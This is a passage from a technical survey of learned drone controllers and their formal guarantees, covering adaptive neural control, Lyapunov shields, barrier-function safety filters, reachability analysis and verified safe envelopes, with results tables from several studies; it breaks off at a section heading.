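$$\dot{\hat a}=-\lambda\hat a-P\phi^\top R^{-1}(\phi\hat a-y)+P\phi^\top s,$$

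where $y$ is the disturbance force calculated from the measured acceleration, $R$ reflects the noise in that measurement, and the matrix $P$ sets the speed of learning. The term with $\lambda$ makes the controller gradually forget old conditions. The middle term corrects errors in the predicted force, and the last one responds to tracking error.

The last term, the tracking term, is important for the proof. The proof uses a Lyapunov function that combines the tracking error and the error in the weights. Wrong weights push the drone off its path, which adds a product of the two errors to the function's rate of change. The tracking term adds the same product with the opposite sign, so the two cancel.

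The theorem states that the position error converges exponentially to at most

$$\sup_t\Big[C_1\lVert d\rVert+C_2\lVert\epsilon\rVert+C_3\big(\lambda\lVert a\rVert+\lVert\dot a\rVert\big)\Big].$$

Here $a$ is the best set of weights for the current wind, $d$ is the force that even those weights cannot reproduce, and $\epsilon$ is the measurement noise. The constants depend on the gains and on $\phi$. A fast change in the wind makes $\dot a$ large and loosens the bound. Even in a steady wind that $\phi$ represents perfectly, the bound is not zero, because $\lambda$ keeps pulling the weights towards zero. In exchange, the drone does not need to fly the special manoeuvres that many adaptive controllers require to identify every weight.

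O'Connell and colleagues flew a 2.6 kg quadrotor around a 2.5 m wide figure-eight in a wind tunnel. The table gives the mean position error in centimetres.

| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written law with an integral term | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| INDI, which estimates the force directly | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
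| Neural-Fly with a constant in place of $\phi$ | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly with $\phi$ from another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

The stability theorem also applies to the version with a constant, so stability doesn't depend on the training. The trained network reduces $d$, which reduces the tracking error. The network still helped in winds up to twice as strong as any in its training data.

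The same drone, which is 85 cm wide, also flew through 110-cm-wide gates at up to 2.7 m/s in a 3.1 m/s wind. Outdoors with satellite positioning, the mean error was 7.5 cm in a gentle breeze. In *Adaptive Neural Control*, Villanueva Aguado (2023) separately implemented the method on a small Parrot drone with damaged propellers and measured about 60% better tracking than with the hand-written law alone.

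All these flights left thrust to spare. O'Connell and colleagues write that control near the limits of the motors needs further research.

### Adapting the whole network

Neural-Fly can represent only wind forces that are a weighted sum of the outputs of $\phi$. *Self-Supervised Meta-Learning for All-Layer DNN-Based Adaptive Control with Stability Guarantees* (He, Choudhary and Shi, 2024) removes this restriction by updating every layer of the network in flight.

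The proof becomes harder because the network's output is no longer proportional to the parameters being updated, so the cancellation is only approximate. The proof treats the network as linear near its best parameters and assumes that the remaining error, the disturbance and the network output are all bounded. Clipping can ensure the bound on the output. The controller applies spectral normalization after each update because adaptation could otherwise make the network steeper and steeper.

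On a 42-gram Crazyflie in the wind of two fans, the position error was 5.3 cm. Updating only the last layer, as Neural-Fly does, gave 6.6 cm, INDI gave 7.0 cm, and a conventional controller gave 8.7 cm. The restriction to a weighted sum therefore added 1.3 cm in this test, about a fifth of the 6.6 cm error. He and colleagues name the slow response of the drone's attitude as a remaining limit, which their proof does not include.

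Adaptive controllers can also adjust their weights to a collision or sudden gust that lasts a fraction of a second, then make poor predictions after it has passed. *Dual Gradient Consensus for Adaptive Learning to Transient Out-of-Distribution Disturbances* (Tan and Tzoumas, 2026) describes a method that compares each proposed update with recent and older ones and suppresses it if it agrees with neither. In simulation, this method had the lowest average position error for all four disturbance patterns tested.

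### A stable network beside a stable controller

Pries and Ryll give the network more freedom. It does not have to predict a force, and can add any acceleration to the one that a conventional tracking controller $k$ requests. The restriction is on what it takes in:

$$\hat x_t=\hat G(x_{t-1},u_{t-1}), \qquad u_t=k(x_t)+Q(x_t-\hat x_t,\ r_t).$$

The model $\hat G$ predicts the current state from the previous one. The network $Q$ receives the difference between the actual and predicted states, together with upcoming points $r_t$ on the plan.

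If the model is exact, this difference equals the latest disturbance, whatever the drone is doing, so $Q$ is outside the feedback loop. $Q$ turns a bounded disturbance into a bounded extra command, which causes only a bounded error if $k$ already makes the closed loop contracting. $Q$ must also be contracting, because its internal memory could otherwise grow without limit. Pries and Ryll use a recurrent equilibrium network, whose formula makes it contracting for any parameter values, so ordinary gradient training cannot break this property.

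Pries and Ryll describe the resulting guarantee as "universal", but it depends on several conditions. They assume that $k$ makes the loop contracting and do not prove this for the controller they use. They also prove the result only for an exact model, whereas their simulator includes drag that the controller's model omits. Because drag depends on velocity, the prediction error depends on the drone's motion, which puts $Q$ back inside the feedback loop. They note that $Q$ then needs a Lipschitz limit, but they give no value for the network in the experiments.

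Saturation is a more basic problem. The drone weighs 7.1 newtons, and its rotors can together produce 34 newtons. Holding its height takes part of that, leaving at most 33 newtons for sideways force. A steady sideways push of 35 newtons is a bounded disturbance, but no controller could stop it from carrying the drone away without limit.

Smaller pushes can also exceed the limit when the drone is manoeuvring. In one simulation, the drone flew a circle at 15 m/s with an acceleration of 40 m/s² while a force of 15 newtons pushed it sideways. Staying on the path would have taken about 44 newtons where the push pointed away from the centre of the circle. The network kept the error well below that of the other controllers, but the theorem does not cover saturated motors, so it cannot explain this result.

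Pries and Ryll also simulated 30 feasible trajectories under each of several changes. The table gives position errors, excluding crashed flights, and crash rates.

| Change | Controller $k$ alone | Model predictive control | $k$ with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% more drag | 0.74 m, 7% | 0.73 m, 0% | 0.67 m, 0% |
| 30% more mass | 0.89 m, 7% | 0.78 m, 10% | 0.62 m, 0% |
| Force of 10 newtons | 0.33 m, 0% | 0.29 m, 0% | 0.22 m, 0% |
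| Force of 15 newtons | 0.65 m, 7% | 0.71 m, 27% | 0.34 m, 3% |

The 3% is one crash in 30 flights. The zeros are compatible with true crash rates of up to about 10%.

On three trajectories that required more than the motors could deliver, the network reduced the error of $k$ by at least 40%, to between 1.1 and 1.4 m. Predictive control was more accurate on two of the three but took about 3 ms per command, compared with 0.6 ms for the network. Pries and Ryll also flew a real drone along a racing trajectory in strong wind. The network gave the smallest error, though they plot the errors without stating an average.

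### Lyapunov shields

A shield leaves the learned policy free to propose any command and corrects the command if it would make a Lyapunov function $V$ fall too slowly. In a system whose motion depends linearly on the command $\tau$, the rate of change of $V$ is $a+b^\top\tau$, where $a$ and $b$ depend on the state. Requiring $\dot V\le-\alpha V$ then means $b^\top\tau\le c$, with $c=-a-\alpha V$. The smallest correction that achieves this is

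$$\tau^*=\tau-\frac{\max(0,\ b^\top\tau-c)}{\lVert b\rVert^2}\,b.$$

Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) use this formula with a learned $V$ in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, so far only on simulated robot arms. They point out that the formula fails where $b$ is zero, because no command affects $V$ there. The shield works everywhere only if $V$ falls fast enough by itself at those states.

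For the level drone, much depends on the choice of $V$. With $V=4p^2+v^2$, the command has no effect on the rate of change of $V$ when the drone is at rest. If the drone is at rest 0.1 m above its target, $V$ is positive and no command can make $V$ decrease at that instant. With $V=3p^2+(p+v)^2$, the command has no effect on this rate when $v=-p$, but the drone is then moving towards its target and $V$ decreases at a rate of $2V$ whatever the command.

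Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues (2026) built a shield for a simulated quadrotor in *CALOS*. The shield corrects a reinforcement learning policy's torque commands so that a hand-designed $V$ decreases and the drone tilts no more than 60 degrees. On the training trajectory, the shielded policy had a sideways error of 0.069 m, compared with 0.157 m for the same kind of policy trained without a shield. When the shield was switched off after training, the error was 0.067 m, so the improvement came from the shield's effect on training rather than from its corrections in flight.

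When the drone started far from its path, its roll reached 99.9 degrees, exceeding the 60-degree limit, even though the solver always found a torque that met the conditions. This may be because $V$ adds a tilt term to a rotation term, much like $4p^2+v^2$. When the drone is tilted but barely rotating, reducing $V$ takes a very large torque, and the optimization has no torque limit. This $V$ also uses level flight as the target, and Cesareo and colleagues note that this causes unnecessary corrections when the drone has to stay tilted, as a racing drone nearly always does.

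*Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) restricts learning further by letting the policy choose only from a library of controllers certified before flight, so no choice needs correcting.

### Compared with unrestricted reinforcement learning

O'Connell and colleagues and Pries and Ryll measure tracking error against model-based controllers, not against an unrestricted learned policy. The nearest comparison is *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025), a simulation study that compares reinforcement learning with a hand-written tracking law without a learned term. Earlier studies had often tuned such laws manually for hovering. Kunapuli and colleagues optimized both controllers for the same objective on the same trajectories, and gave both the same information about the path ahead.

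The policy trained with reinforcement learning had an average position error of 0.119 m, compared with 0.158 m for the hand-written law. It corrected large initial errors faster but kept a small permanent offset, while the hand-written law's error went to zero.

The difference was larger when a drone with a fixed arm had to catch a thrown ball, a task that rewards speed. Both controllers caught nearly every ball when they had two seconds to react, but with 1.09 seconds the learned policy caught all of them and the hand-written law caught 37%. Kunapuli and colleagues suggest that the law's fixed hierarchy, in which a position controller sets targets for an attitude controller, may limit very agile motion. All the flown designs described above use that hierarchy.

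The hierarchy also protects against errors in the simulator. When the researchers optimized both controllers without motor lag or thrust limits and then added these effects for testing, the error was 0.86 m for the learned policy and 0.23 m for the hand-written law.

Following a plan is a further disadvantage in a race. The network can correct for wind and drag, but it cannot switch to a different line through the gates when the drone falls behind. The plan must also leave enough thrust for corrections, or the motors saturate and the proof no longer applies. Pries and Ryll's drone can accelerate sideways at 46 m/s² while holding its height. To leave enough thrust to resist a 15-newton push from any side, the plan would have to keep this acceleration below 25 m/s². The speed in a turn of given radius grows with the square root of the acceleration, so the drone would take each turn about 26%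 more slowly.

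## Safety filters and proven safe envelopes

An unverified policy can fly a drone safely if a simpler component, called a safety filter, checks every command before it reaches the motors. The filter changes only commands that would take the drone out of a set of safe states. The proof covers only the filter and the safe set, so the policy can be any size, and a team can retrain it without a new proof.

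The Lyapunov shields in the last section also correct commands, but they require progress towards a target at every moment. A filter only has to keep the drone inside a set, which leaves a racing policy much more freedom.

### Control barrier functions

Suppose the drone's state changes at the rate $f(x)+g(x)u$, where $u$ is the command. A control barrier function $h$ is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For every state in the set, at least one permitted command must satisfy

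$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ge-\alpha\,h(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The left-hand side is the rate of change of $h$. On the edge of the set, $h$ may not fall at all. Further inside it may fall, but only in proportion to its value. It follows that $h(x(t))\ge e^{-\alpha t}h(x(0))$, so a drone that starts in the set never leaves it.

The filter looks for the permitted command closest to the policy's command $\pi(x)$:

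$$u^*=\arg\min_{u\in U}\ \lVert u-\pi(x)\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to the inequality above.}$$

This is a quadratic program because the objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in $u$. If the policy's command already satisfies the constraint, the filter returns it unchanged.

*Safety Considerations in Deep Control Policies with Safety Barrier Certificates Under Uncertainty* (Hirshberg, Vemprala and Kapoor, 2020) was an early application to racing. It put a filter around a policy that had learned to race by imitation in a simulator. The barrier is the squared distance to the gate's frame minus a squared margin, so the opening stays free, and the frame is enlarged to allow for errors in its estimated position. The filter made flights safer, most of all on the harder tracks. But it assumes the controller can set the drone's velocity at will, apart from a bounded error, which is far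 from true at racing speed.

### When thrust acts only through acceleration

Thrust changes a drone's acceleration, not its velocity, so the command does not appear in the rate of change of the distance to an obstacle. The basic inequality then gives the filter nothing to adjust. Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, works through the standard remedy, which is to differentiate twice. Let $r$ be the drone's position relative to the centre of a round obstacle, $v$ its velocity, $u$ its acceleration and $d$ the required clearance. Then

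$$h=\lVert r\rVert^2-d^2,\qquad \dot h=2\,r\cdot v,\qquad \ddot h=2\lVert v\rVert^2+2\,r\cdot u.$$

Define $\psi=\dot h+\alpha_1h$ and require $\dot\psi\ge-\alpha_2\psi$. This inequality contains $u$ and is linear in it. It keeps $\psi$ from becoming negative, so $\dot h\ge-\alpha_1h$, which keeps $h$ from becoming negative.

The drone must therefore start with $\psi\ge0$ as well as $h\ge 0$. A drone that is outside the obstacle but approaching it too fast has $\psi<0$, so the theorem does not cover it. The theorem also assumes that the quadratic program has a solution throughout the flight.

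With a single obstacle and no acceleration limit, the correction points directly away from the obstacle's centre. A drone flying straight at the centre will brake and stop in front of the obstacle, because the program adds no sideways correction.

In Rahmadiansah's simulations, the unfiltered controller violated the required obstacle clearance by about 1.5 m, while the filtered one kept it with at most a millimetre to spare. Both results assume that the drone instantly achieves any acceleration within its limits.

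A real quadrotor has to tilt first. Tscholl, Nakka and Gunter (2026), in *FastBridge*, calculate the effect of this on a barrier that depends on position and velocity. If the filter requests the acceleration $a_{\text{cmd}}$ and the drone achieves $a_{\text{real}}$, then

$$\dot h_{\text{real}}=\dot h_{\text{cmd}}+\nabla_v h\cdot(a_{\text{real}}-a_{\text{cmd}}).$$

The filter checks only the first term on the right. In simulation, the second term was small below 1 m/s and grew rapidly with speed. Including the rotation in the filter's model removes this error but requires more derivatives, because the turning forces first affect the fourth derivative of position. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) takes this approach and reports three real flights without a collision.

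### Room to stop

As an illustration, take a drone that flies towards a wall at 28 m/s and can brake at 20 m/s². It needs

$$\frac{28^2}{2\times20}=19.6\ \text{m}$$

to stop. If $D$ is the distance to the wall, $v$ the approach speed and $b$ the maximum deceleration, the matching barrier is $h=D-v^2/(2b)$. When the drone decelerates at a rate $a$, this barrier changes at the rate $v(a/b-1)$. On the edge of the safe set the filter therefore has to order full braking, which the drone can always deliver.

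The two-step construction is more conservative. For a flat wall, with $h=D$, the condition $\psi\ge0$ becomes $v\le\alpha_1D$. Slowing to a stop along that limit requires a deceleration of $\alpha_1v$, so a drone that flies at 28 m/s and can brake at up to 20 m/s² can use an $\alpha_1$ of at most 0.71 per second. It must then start braking 39.2 m from the wall, twice its minimum stopping distance.

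Requiring a drone to have room to stop rules out racing in a small hall, even if the stopping distance is calculated exactly. A drone flying at 28 m/s cannot stop safely from any position in a hall less than 19.6 m long, and one with 5 m of free space ahead may fly at no more than 14 m/s. Racing drones routinely fly towards walls and nets too fast to stop in time, and avoid them by turning.

### What a less cautious filter needs

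A filter that permits such flight must account for ways to avoid an obstacle without stopping. If the drone has to move 1 m sideways to miss a pole, it can do so in 0.32 seconds by accelerating at 20 m/s². At 28 m/s it covers 8.9 m in that time, less than half its stopping distance. Turning away from a wide wall at constant speed takes more room than stopping, because the turn has a radius of 39.2 m. The best escape therefore depends on the obstacle's shape as well as the drone's velocity, its thrust limits and the time it needs to tilt.

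One improvement is to consider the direction of flight. The barrier that Tscholl and colleagues use checks whether the drone's present course, continued in a straight line, would hit the obstacle. For a sphere of radius $R$, the course misses if

$$\lVert r\rVert^2-\frac{(r\cdot v)^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\ge R^2.$$

The drone may then pass close to an obstacle at full speed, provided it is not heading into it.

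A barrier function can also be learned from simulated emergency manoeuvres. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) label a state safe only if at least one such manoeuvre, simulated with the actuator limits, avoids the collision. They then train a neural barrier on these labels. On 200 new layouts of a simulated car race at 4 m/s, the planner alone was unsafe in 12 runs, and the planner filtered by this barrier was unsafe in none. Both had the same success rate.

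A drone that makes an emergency manoeuvre to avoid one gate must still be able to avoid any obstacles behind it, so the safe set depends on the whole track.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set there is, the set of all states from which some sequence of commands avoids every obstacle. Let $l(x)$ be the distance to the nearest obstacle, negative inside it. The value function is the closest approach during the rest of the flight under the best possible control:

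$$V(x,t)=\max_{u(\cdot)}\ \min_{t\le\tau\le T}\ l(x(\tau)).$$

If $V(x,0)$ is positive, the drone can avoid a collision until time $T$. If it is negative, no controller can save it. The function satisfies

$$\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\max_{u}\nabla V\cdot f(x,u),\ \ l(x)-V\Big\}=0,\qquad V(x,T)=l(x),$$

where $f(x,u)$ is now the full rate of change of the state. Either the closest approach lies ahead, in which case $V$ stays constant along the best flight, or it is happening now, and $V$ equals $l$. The command that maximizes $\nabla V\cdot f$ is the best evasive action, so the method yields a safety controller as well as a safe set.

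Classical solvers work backwards from $T$ on a grid of states. With 100 points along each axis, 13 state variables require $10^{26}$ values. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, put the practical limit at five or six dimensions.

Earlier work therefore used a simplified model of the drone. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) treated only vertical flight and let an onboard controller stabilize sideways motion. It stored the safety function and policy as look-up tables. With this protection, a real quadrotor could begin learning in mid-air with an untrained controller.

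DeepReach, a 2021 method, replaces the grid with a neural network trained to make the left-hand side of the equation zero at random states and times. This training signal can be too weak. Feng and colleagues tested DeepReach on a drone that moves only vertically between a floor and a ceiling, a problem small enough to solve on a grid. The network converged to a physically impossible solution, and no part of its safe set passed verification.

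Their own method adds examples from model predictive control. For each of many random states, a program simulates 100 random variations of a command sequence, keeps the one that stays furthest from the obstacles, and repeats this ten times. This gives an approximate value for that state. The network trains on both these values and the equation, starting near time $T$ and gradually extending the horizon back to zero. A final phase penalizes states that the network wrongly classifies as safe. For the vertical drone, 300 starting states were enough to recover a verified safe set that filled 24.6% of the state space, compared with 26.2% for the true one.

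### A 13-state quadrotor

In the larger test, a quadrotor with 13 state variables had to avoid a vertical cylinder of radius 0.5 m. Its speed was at most 5 m/s along each axis, and its position was within 3 m of the cylinder's centre in each direction.

The network's safe set is only a candidate, so Feng and colleagues use conformal prediction to compute a margin $\delta$ and keep only the states whose predicted value exceeds it. With confidence $1-10^{-16}$, a random state from the remaining set has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsafe. About 37,000 random starts without a collision would justify that statement, by the formula for a record without failures.

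| Method | Share of the state space in the safe set | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Equation and predictive control together | 93.69% | 3.0 hours |
| Equation only (DeepReach) | 71.26% | 1.6 hours |
| Neural barrier function | 51.70%, not verified | 6.0 hours |
| Predictive control examples only | 42.99% | 2.5 hours |

The drone already touches the cylinder in 3.09% of the states, so no method could exceed 96.91%. The new method comes close to that limit. The neural barrier's percentage might be lower after verification, because the statistical correction does not apply to it.

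As with any such bound, the failure rate is an average over the whole set. Mistakes about which states are safe are most likely near the edge, where a safety filter intervenes, so a policy that keeps pushing the drone there could encounter unsafe states far more often than once in a thousand.

The guarantee also covers only one second, so it does not prove that the drone can avoid a crash afterwards. With the angular acceleration the model allows, tilting by 90 degrees and stopping the rotation takes almost 0.9 seconds, and braking from 28 m/s at 20 m/s² takes 1.4 seconds. Feng and colleagues note, however, that value functions for collision avoidance usually converge over short horizons. The model has no wind, and it lets the rotors push down as hard as they push up.

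The same method produced a filter for a simulated model racing car with a top speed of 8 m/s. Without the filter, an imitation policy left the track in all 30 test runs, after 36 m on average. With the filter, it stayed on the track for the full 25 seconds in every run and covered 187 m on average, or 7.5 m/s, which is close to the car's top speed.

### When the program has no solution

A quadratic program has no solution if no permitted command satisfies all its constraints. If the drone in the illustration is 15 m from the wall at 28 m/s, it must decelerate at 26 m/s² to stop in time but can manage only 20 m/s². The constraints from two obstacles can also conflict, with one requiring acceleration to the left and the other to the right. A barrier that ignores motor limits can let the drone reach such a state even though every earlier command satisfied the inequality.

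One response is to penalize violations of the barrier constraint instead of forbidding them. Vamsi and colleagues relax only this constraint and keep the actuator limits strict, so their program always has a solution. However, the barrier no longer guarantees safety when the solution violates the constraint.

A predictive safety filter avoids the problem by planning ahead. At each step it computes a sequence of commands. The first command should be as close as possible to the policy's, all predicted states must be safe, and the last state must lie in a small set where a known controller can keep the drone indefinitely. Once such a plan exists, the next step also has a solution, because the filter can use the rest of the old plan followed by one command from the known controller. This still holds with bounded model errors if the constraints leave a large enough margin.

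The basic filter minimizes only the immediate correction, so the drone may fly at full speed up to a constraint and then jerk back repeatedly. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) minimizes the corrections over several future steps, which reduced the jerking on a Crazyflie drone by more than a factor of four. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes policies trained with the filter on, so that they learned to work with it. In one test, a real Crazyflie flew two figure-eights in 15 seconds, which is slow compared with racing.

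### Switching to a backup controller

Keeping one emergency manoeuvre ready takes less computation than searching for a plan. In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) built a filter that does this for a drone flown remotely by a human pilot. The filter does not depend on who or what issues the commands, so it would work the same way with a neural network.

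The backup controller brings the drone to a stop and moves it away from the boundary if it is too close. From the current state, the filter simulates this manoeuvre and records $h_I$, the smallest safety margin along the way, including whether the drone has nearly stopped at the end. As long as $h_I$ is positive, the drone has a safe way out. The filter then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command $u_b$:

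$$u=\lambda\,u_{\text{pilot}}+(1-\lambda)\,u_b,\qquad \lambda=1-\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\beta\,h_I}{v_\perp}\Big),$$

where $v_\perp$ is the speed towards the boundary and $\beta$ is a tuning constant. Far from the boundary the pilot has full control. At $h_I=0$ the backup controller does, and it is able to keep the drone safe from there. There is no program to solve, and the motor limits hold because both commands respect them.

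The calculation takes 0.35 ms on a 10-gram microcontroller and runs 400 times a second. In one test, the pilot flew at 104 km/h towards an invisible wall and kept trying to cross it. The drone began braking 15 m away and stopped 1.7 m short, which implies an average deceleration of about 31 m/s². In another test, the pilot cut the throttle at a height of 70 m to imitate a lost radio link. The drone reached 60 km/h on the way down and stopped 1.8 m above the ground.

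These are real results at racing speed, but the safe set still requires room to stop. The drone could reach 104 km/h because the wall was 40 m from its start. Singletary and colleagues point out that blending slows the drone near a boundary, even when the drone is flying parallel to it. A quadratic program allows fast flight along the boundary, which they expect to matter for avoiding collisions in a race.

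Tscholl and colleagues combine the two ideas. Their filter solves a quadratic program and applies the backup command only when the program has no solution. They tested it on a 459-gram quadrotor in a room reconstructed from images as 87,356 small ellipsoids. In four flights, the program had no solution at one of 4,092 control steps, and the drone never came closer than 0.167 m to an obstacle. At 2.8% of the steps, however, the drone was in a state for which the simulated backup manoeuvre no longer had a certificate, mostly because of delays and motor lag that the model omits. Tscholl and colleagues plan to replace the backup stop with an escape manoeuvre that preserves speed.

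A safety filter can fail if its model of the drone is wrong. In *Optimized Control Invariance Conditions for Uncertain Input-Constrained Nonlinear Control Systems* (2023), a filter with a simple linear model failed to keep a falling Crazyflie drone within the safe set. After five neural networks had learned to correct the model's error, the filter kept the drone from hitting the floor.

### What filtering costs in speed

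How much a safety filter reduces performance depends on the barrier and on how often the filter has to act. In simulation, Tscholl and colleagues compared their direction-based barrier with one that uses only distance. The distance-based filter limited the drone to about 3.5 m/s. The direction-based one allowed 4.5 m/s, although at lower speeds its routes were 15% longer and took 10% more time. Above about 5 m/s, the drone did not reach the goal within the time limit with either filter.

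Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, measured how a safety filter affects a learned policy that flies by depth camera. The filter uses the two-step barrier described above, takes 0.09 ms on average to run, and changed 13% of the commands in simulation. The table compares the policy with and without the filter, over 400 simulated flights for each entry.

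| Target speed | Success without filter | Success with filter | Average speed without | Average speed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 84.5% | 88.75% | 3.03 m/s | 3.00 m/s |
| 5 m/s | 94% | 100% | 4.99 m/s | 4.90 m/s |
| 7 m/s | 52.25% | 75% | 6.99 m/s | 6.79 m/s |
| 9 m/s | 37.25% | 47.5% | 8.70 m/s | 9.00 m/s |

The filter barely slows the drone here and prevents many failures, but at 9 m/s more than half the flights still fail. Some failures are not collisions. Zhang and colleagues think that at 3 m/s the filter can cancel the drone's forward motion and leave it stuck among obstacles. The filter's guarantee is also weaker than the paper's phrase "provably safe set" implies. The filter considers only the nearest visible obstacle point and places no limit on acceleration, so it can command a manoeuvre the drone cannot fly.

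In real-world tests, the filtered policy flew through a forest at up to 7.5 m/s. In the most cluttered of four indoor courses, it succeeded in eight of ten flights at 7 m/s.

### Verifying a neural barrier

A neural network can represent a barrier function that no one could write by hand, but someone must then verify it. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) require the function to be nonnegative at every starting state, to be negative at every unsafe state, and to satisfy the barrier inequality wherever it is nonnegative. The usual procedure alternates between training and verification, as for Lyapunov functions.

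Li and colleagues' proof of forward invariance for the planar quadrotor, which took 58 hours, is in effect a barrier proof. Most of the work in a barrier proof concerns states the drone will never visit.

Henzinger and colleagues therefore verify the barrier during flight. At each step, a monitor computes a region that contains every state the system could reach in the near future, and a verifier checks the barrier's conditions only on that region. If the check fails, the monitor triggers an emergency response. In their example, a grid has 100 points per dimension, and checking along a single path takes only about 100 points, however many state variables there are. The actual reduction is smaller because the monitor has to cover every path the drone might take.

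If the monitor observes the state every $\varepsilon$ seconds and the emergency response needs $H$ seconds, it must check the next $2\varepsilon+H$ seconds of flight in less than $\varepsilon$ seconds. For the drone that takes 1.4 seconds to stop, with an observation every 10 ms, the monitor must verify 1.42 seconds of possible flight in under 10 ms. The published case study is of a satellite approaching another spacecraft, a slower maneuver than the drone's flight.

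### An envelope proved once

A filter checks each command in flight. The alternative is to prove beforehand that the network will never issue a command the filter would reject. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) does this with a method called VerSAILLE.

A safe envelope is a rule that specifies which commands are allowed in each state without choosing among them. A human proves once, in differential dynamic logic, that any controller that obeys the envelope is safe forever. This logic is a formal language for systems that combine a computer program with continuous motion, and the proof assistant KeYmaera X checks the proofs.

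The planar quadrotor provides an illustration. When it is level, its rotors can accelerate it upwards at up to $b=17$ m/s². If it is at a height $D$ above the floor and descends at speed $v$, it can still stop in time as long as

$$D\ge\frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

With 0.3 m left, this allows a descent at up to 3.2 m/s. Suppose the controller holds each upward acceleration $a$ for a time $T$. While the drone is still descending, the envelope permits $a$ if the same inequality will hold at the next step:

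$$D-vT+\tfrac12aT^2\ \ge\ \frac{(v-aT)^2}{2b}.$$

Full thrust, $a=b$, always satisfies this. A network may choose anything else that does.

The remaining task is to prove that the network's output satisfies the second inequality whenever the state satisfies the first. A neural-network verifier can do this because it involves one evaluation of the network and no flight simulation. Each permitted command leads to a state where the same result applies, so the proof has no time limit. By contrast, the bounds from set-based reachability get looser at every step.

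The inequalities contain squares and products, while most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. A second algorithm, Mosaic, encloses these nonlinear conditions in linear pieces and runs an ordinary verifier on each piece. It then checks each apparent violation against the exact condition, so it neither misses violations nor reports false ones.

Teuber and colleagues tested the method on a car that must not hit the car in front, which has the same braking rule. One network with four layers of 64 neurons was unsafe on about 3% of its inputs. They trained it further on the regions where it had failed, and after two rounds it was safe for unlimited time except at distances below 0.08, where an emergency brake can take over. The proof took 70 seconds. Only one of four reachability tools could prove anything about this network, and it needed 711 seconds to cover 0.009% of the same states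 for a tenth of a second of driving.

They also examined networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft flying level. Two of the eight cases, which differ in the previous advice, were safe. In one of the other six, the network advised a climbing pilot to descend, which led to a near collision six seconds later. Earlier researchers had verified properties of such networks, but these concern single pieces of advice and do not rule out a collision.

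The case studies do not include a drone. For a quadrotor, the envelope would be a harder problem than the network. The braking rule assumes that full deceleration is available immediately, but a tilted drone has to rotate first, so the inequality would need to include tilt and rotation rate. An envelope that requires room to stop would also impose the same 19.6 m as the filter. Racing would require a proven rule that lets the drone fly towards a wall when it cannot stop in time but can still make the turn.

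## From the verified model to the real aircraft

The proofs described so far are about equations, so they apply to a real drone only if it moves as the equations predict, its policy receives the state the proof assumes, and its computer delivers the right commands on time. MonoRace won its races without fully meeting any of these conditions.

### Model error as a disturbance

Bahnam and colleagues compared the forces, turning moments and motor speeds measured on MonoRace's fastest lap with their model's predictions. Most measurements stayed within the 30% range that the team used for its simulated tests, but some fell outside it. The drone still completed the lap, but a proof limited to that range would not have covered this flight.

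A proof can allow for model error by treating it as a disturbance:

$$\dot x=f(x,u)+d,\qquad d=f_{\text{real}}(x,u)-f(x,u).$$

Here $f$ is the model and $f_{\text{real}}$ is the drone's true rate of change. This equation is exact, whatever causes the error $d$. If $|d|$ never exceeds $\varepsilon$ in the region the proof covers, the property also holds for the real flight. The error may depend on things the model leaves out, such as the battery's charge, because the proof lets $d$ vary in any way over time.

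The disturbance $d$ must enter the equations wherever the model can be wrong. In the planar quadrotor model that Wei and colleagues verified, $d$ pushes only sideways. An error in the motors' thrust also changes the vertical acceleration and the rotation, so their proof doesn't cover it.

The bound may also have to be large. MonoRace can produce a thrust of seven times its weight, so a 30% error in its thrust coefficient causes an acceleration error of about 21 m/s² at full thrust. Even a 1% error causes one of 0.7 m/s², while Wei and colleagues' proof tolerates only 0.003 m/s².

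Keeping the uncertain coefficient in the equations as an unknown constant is a tighter approach. The error then shrinks with the thrust, to about 3 m/s² in hover for the same 30%. But each unknown constant adds a dimension for the verifier to search. MonoRace's simulator has 30 such parameters, and splitting each one's range in half just once would produce about a billion boxes.

To justify $\varepsilon$ from data, a team can subtract the model's predicted acceleration from the measured one throughout many flights. The largest recorded difference does not bound the error, because a larger one may occur in a state that no flight reached. A limit on how fast the error changes between recorded states would make a bound possible, as it does for contraction metrics checked on a grid. But that limit is unknown, and no team could fly enough to cover 12 or more state variables densely.

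A statistical bound needs far less data. If a team records the largest error in each of 59 independent flights and uses the highest of these as $\varepsilon$, it can be 95% confident that at most 5% of future flights will have an error above $\varepsilon$. The overall guarantee is then probabilistic, even if the proof that uses $\varepsilon$ is strict. A faster policy needs new flights because it takes the drone into different states.

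### When the policy receives the wrong state

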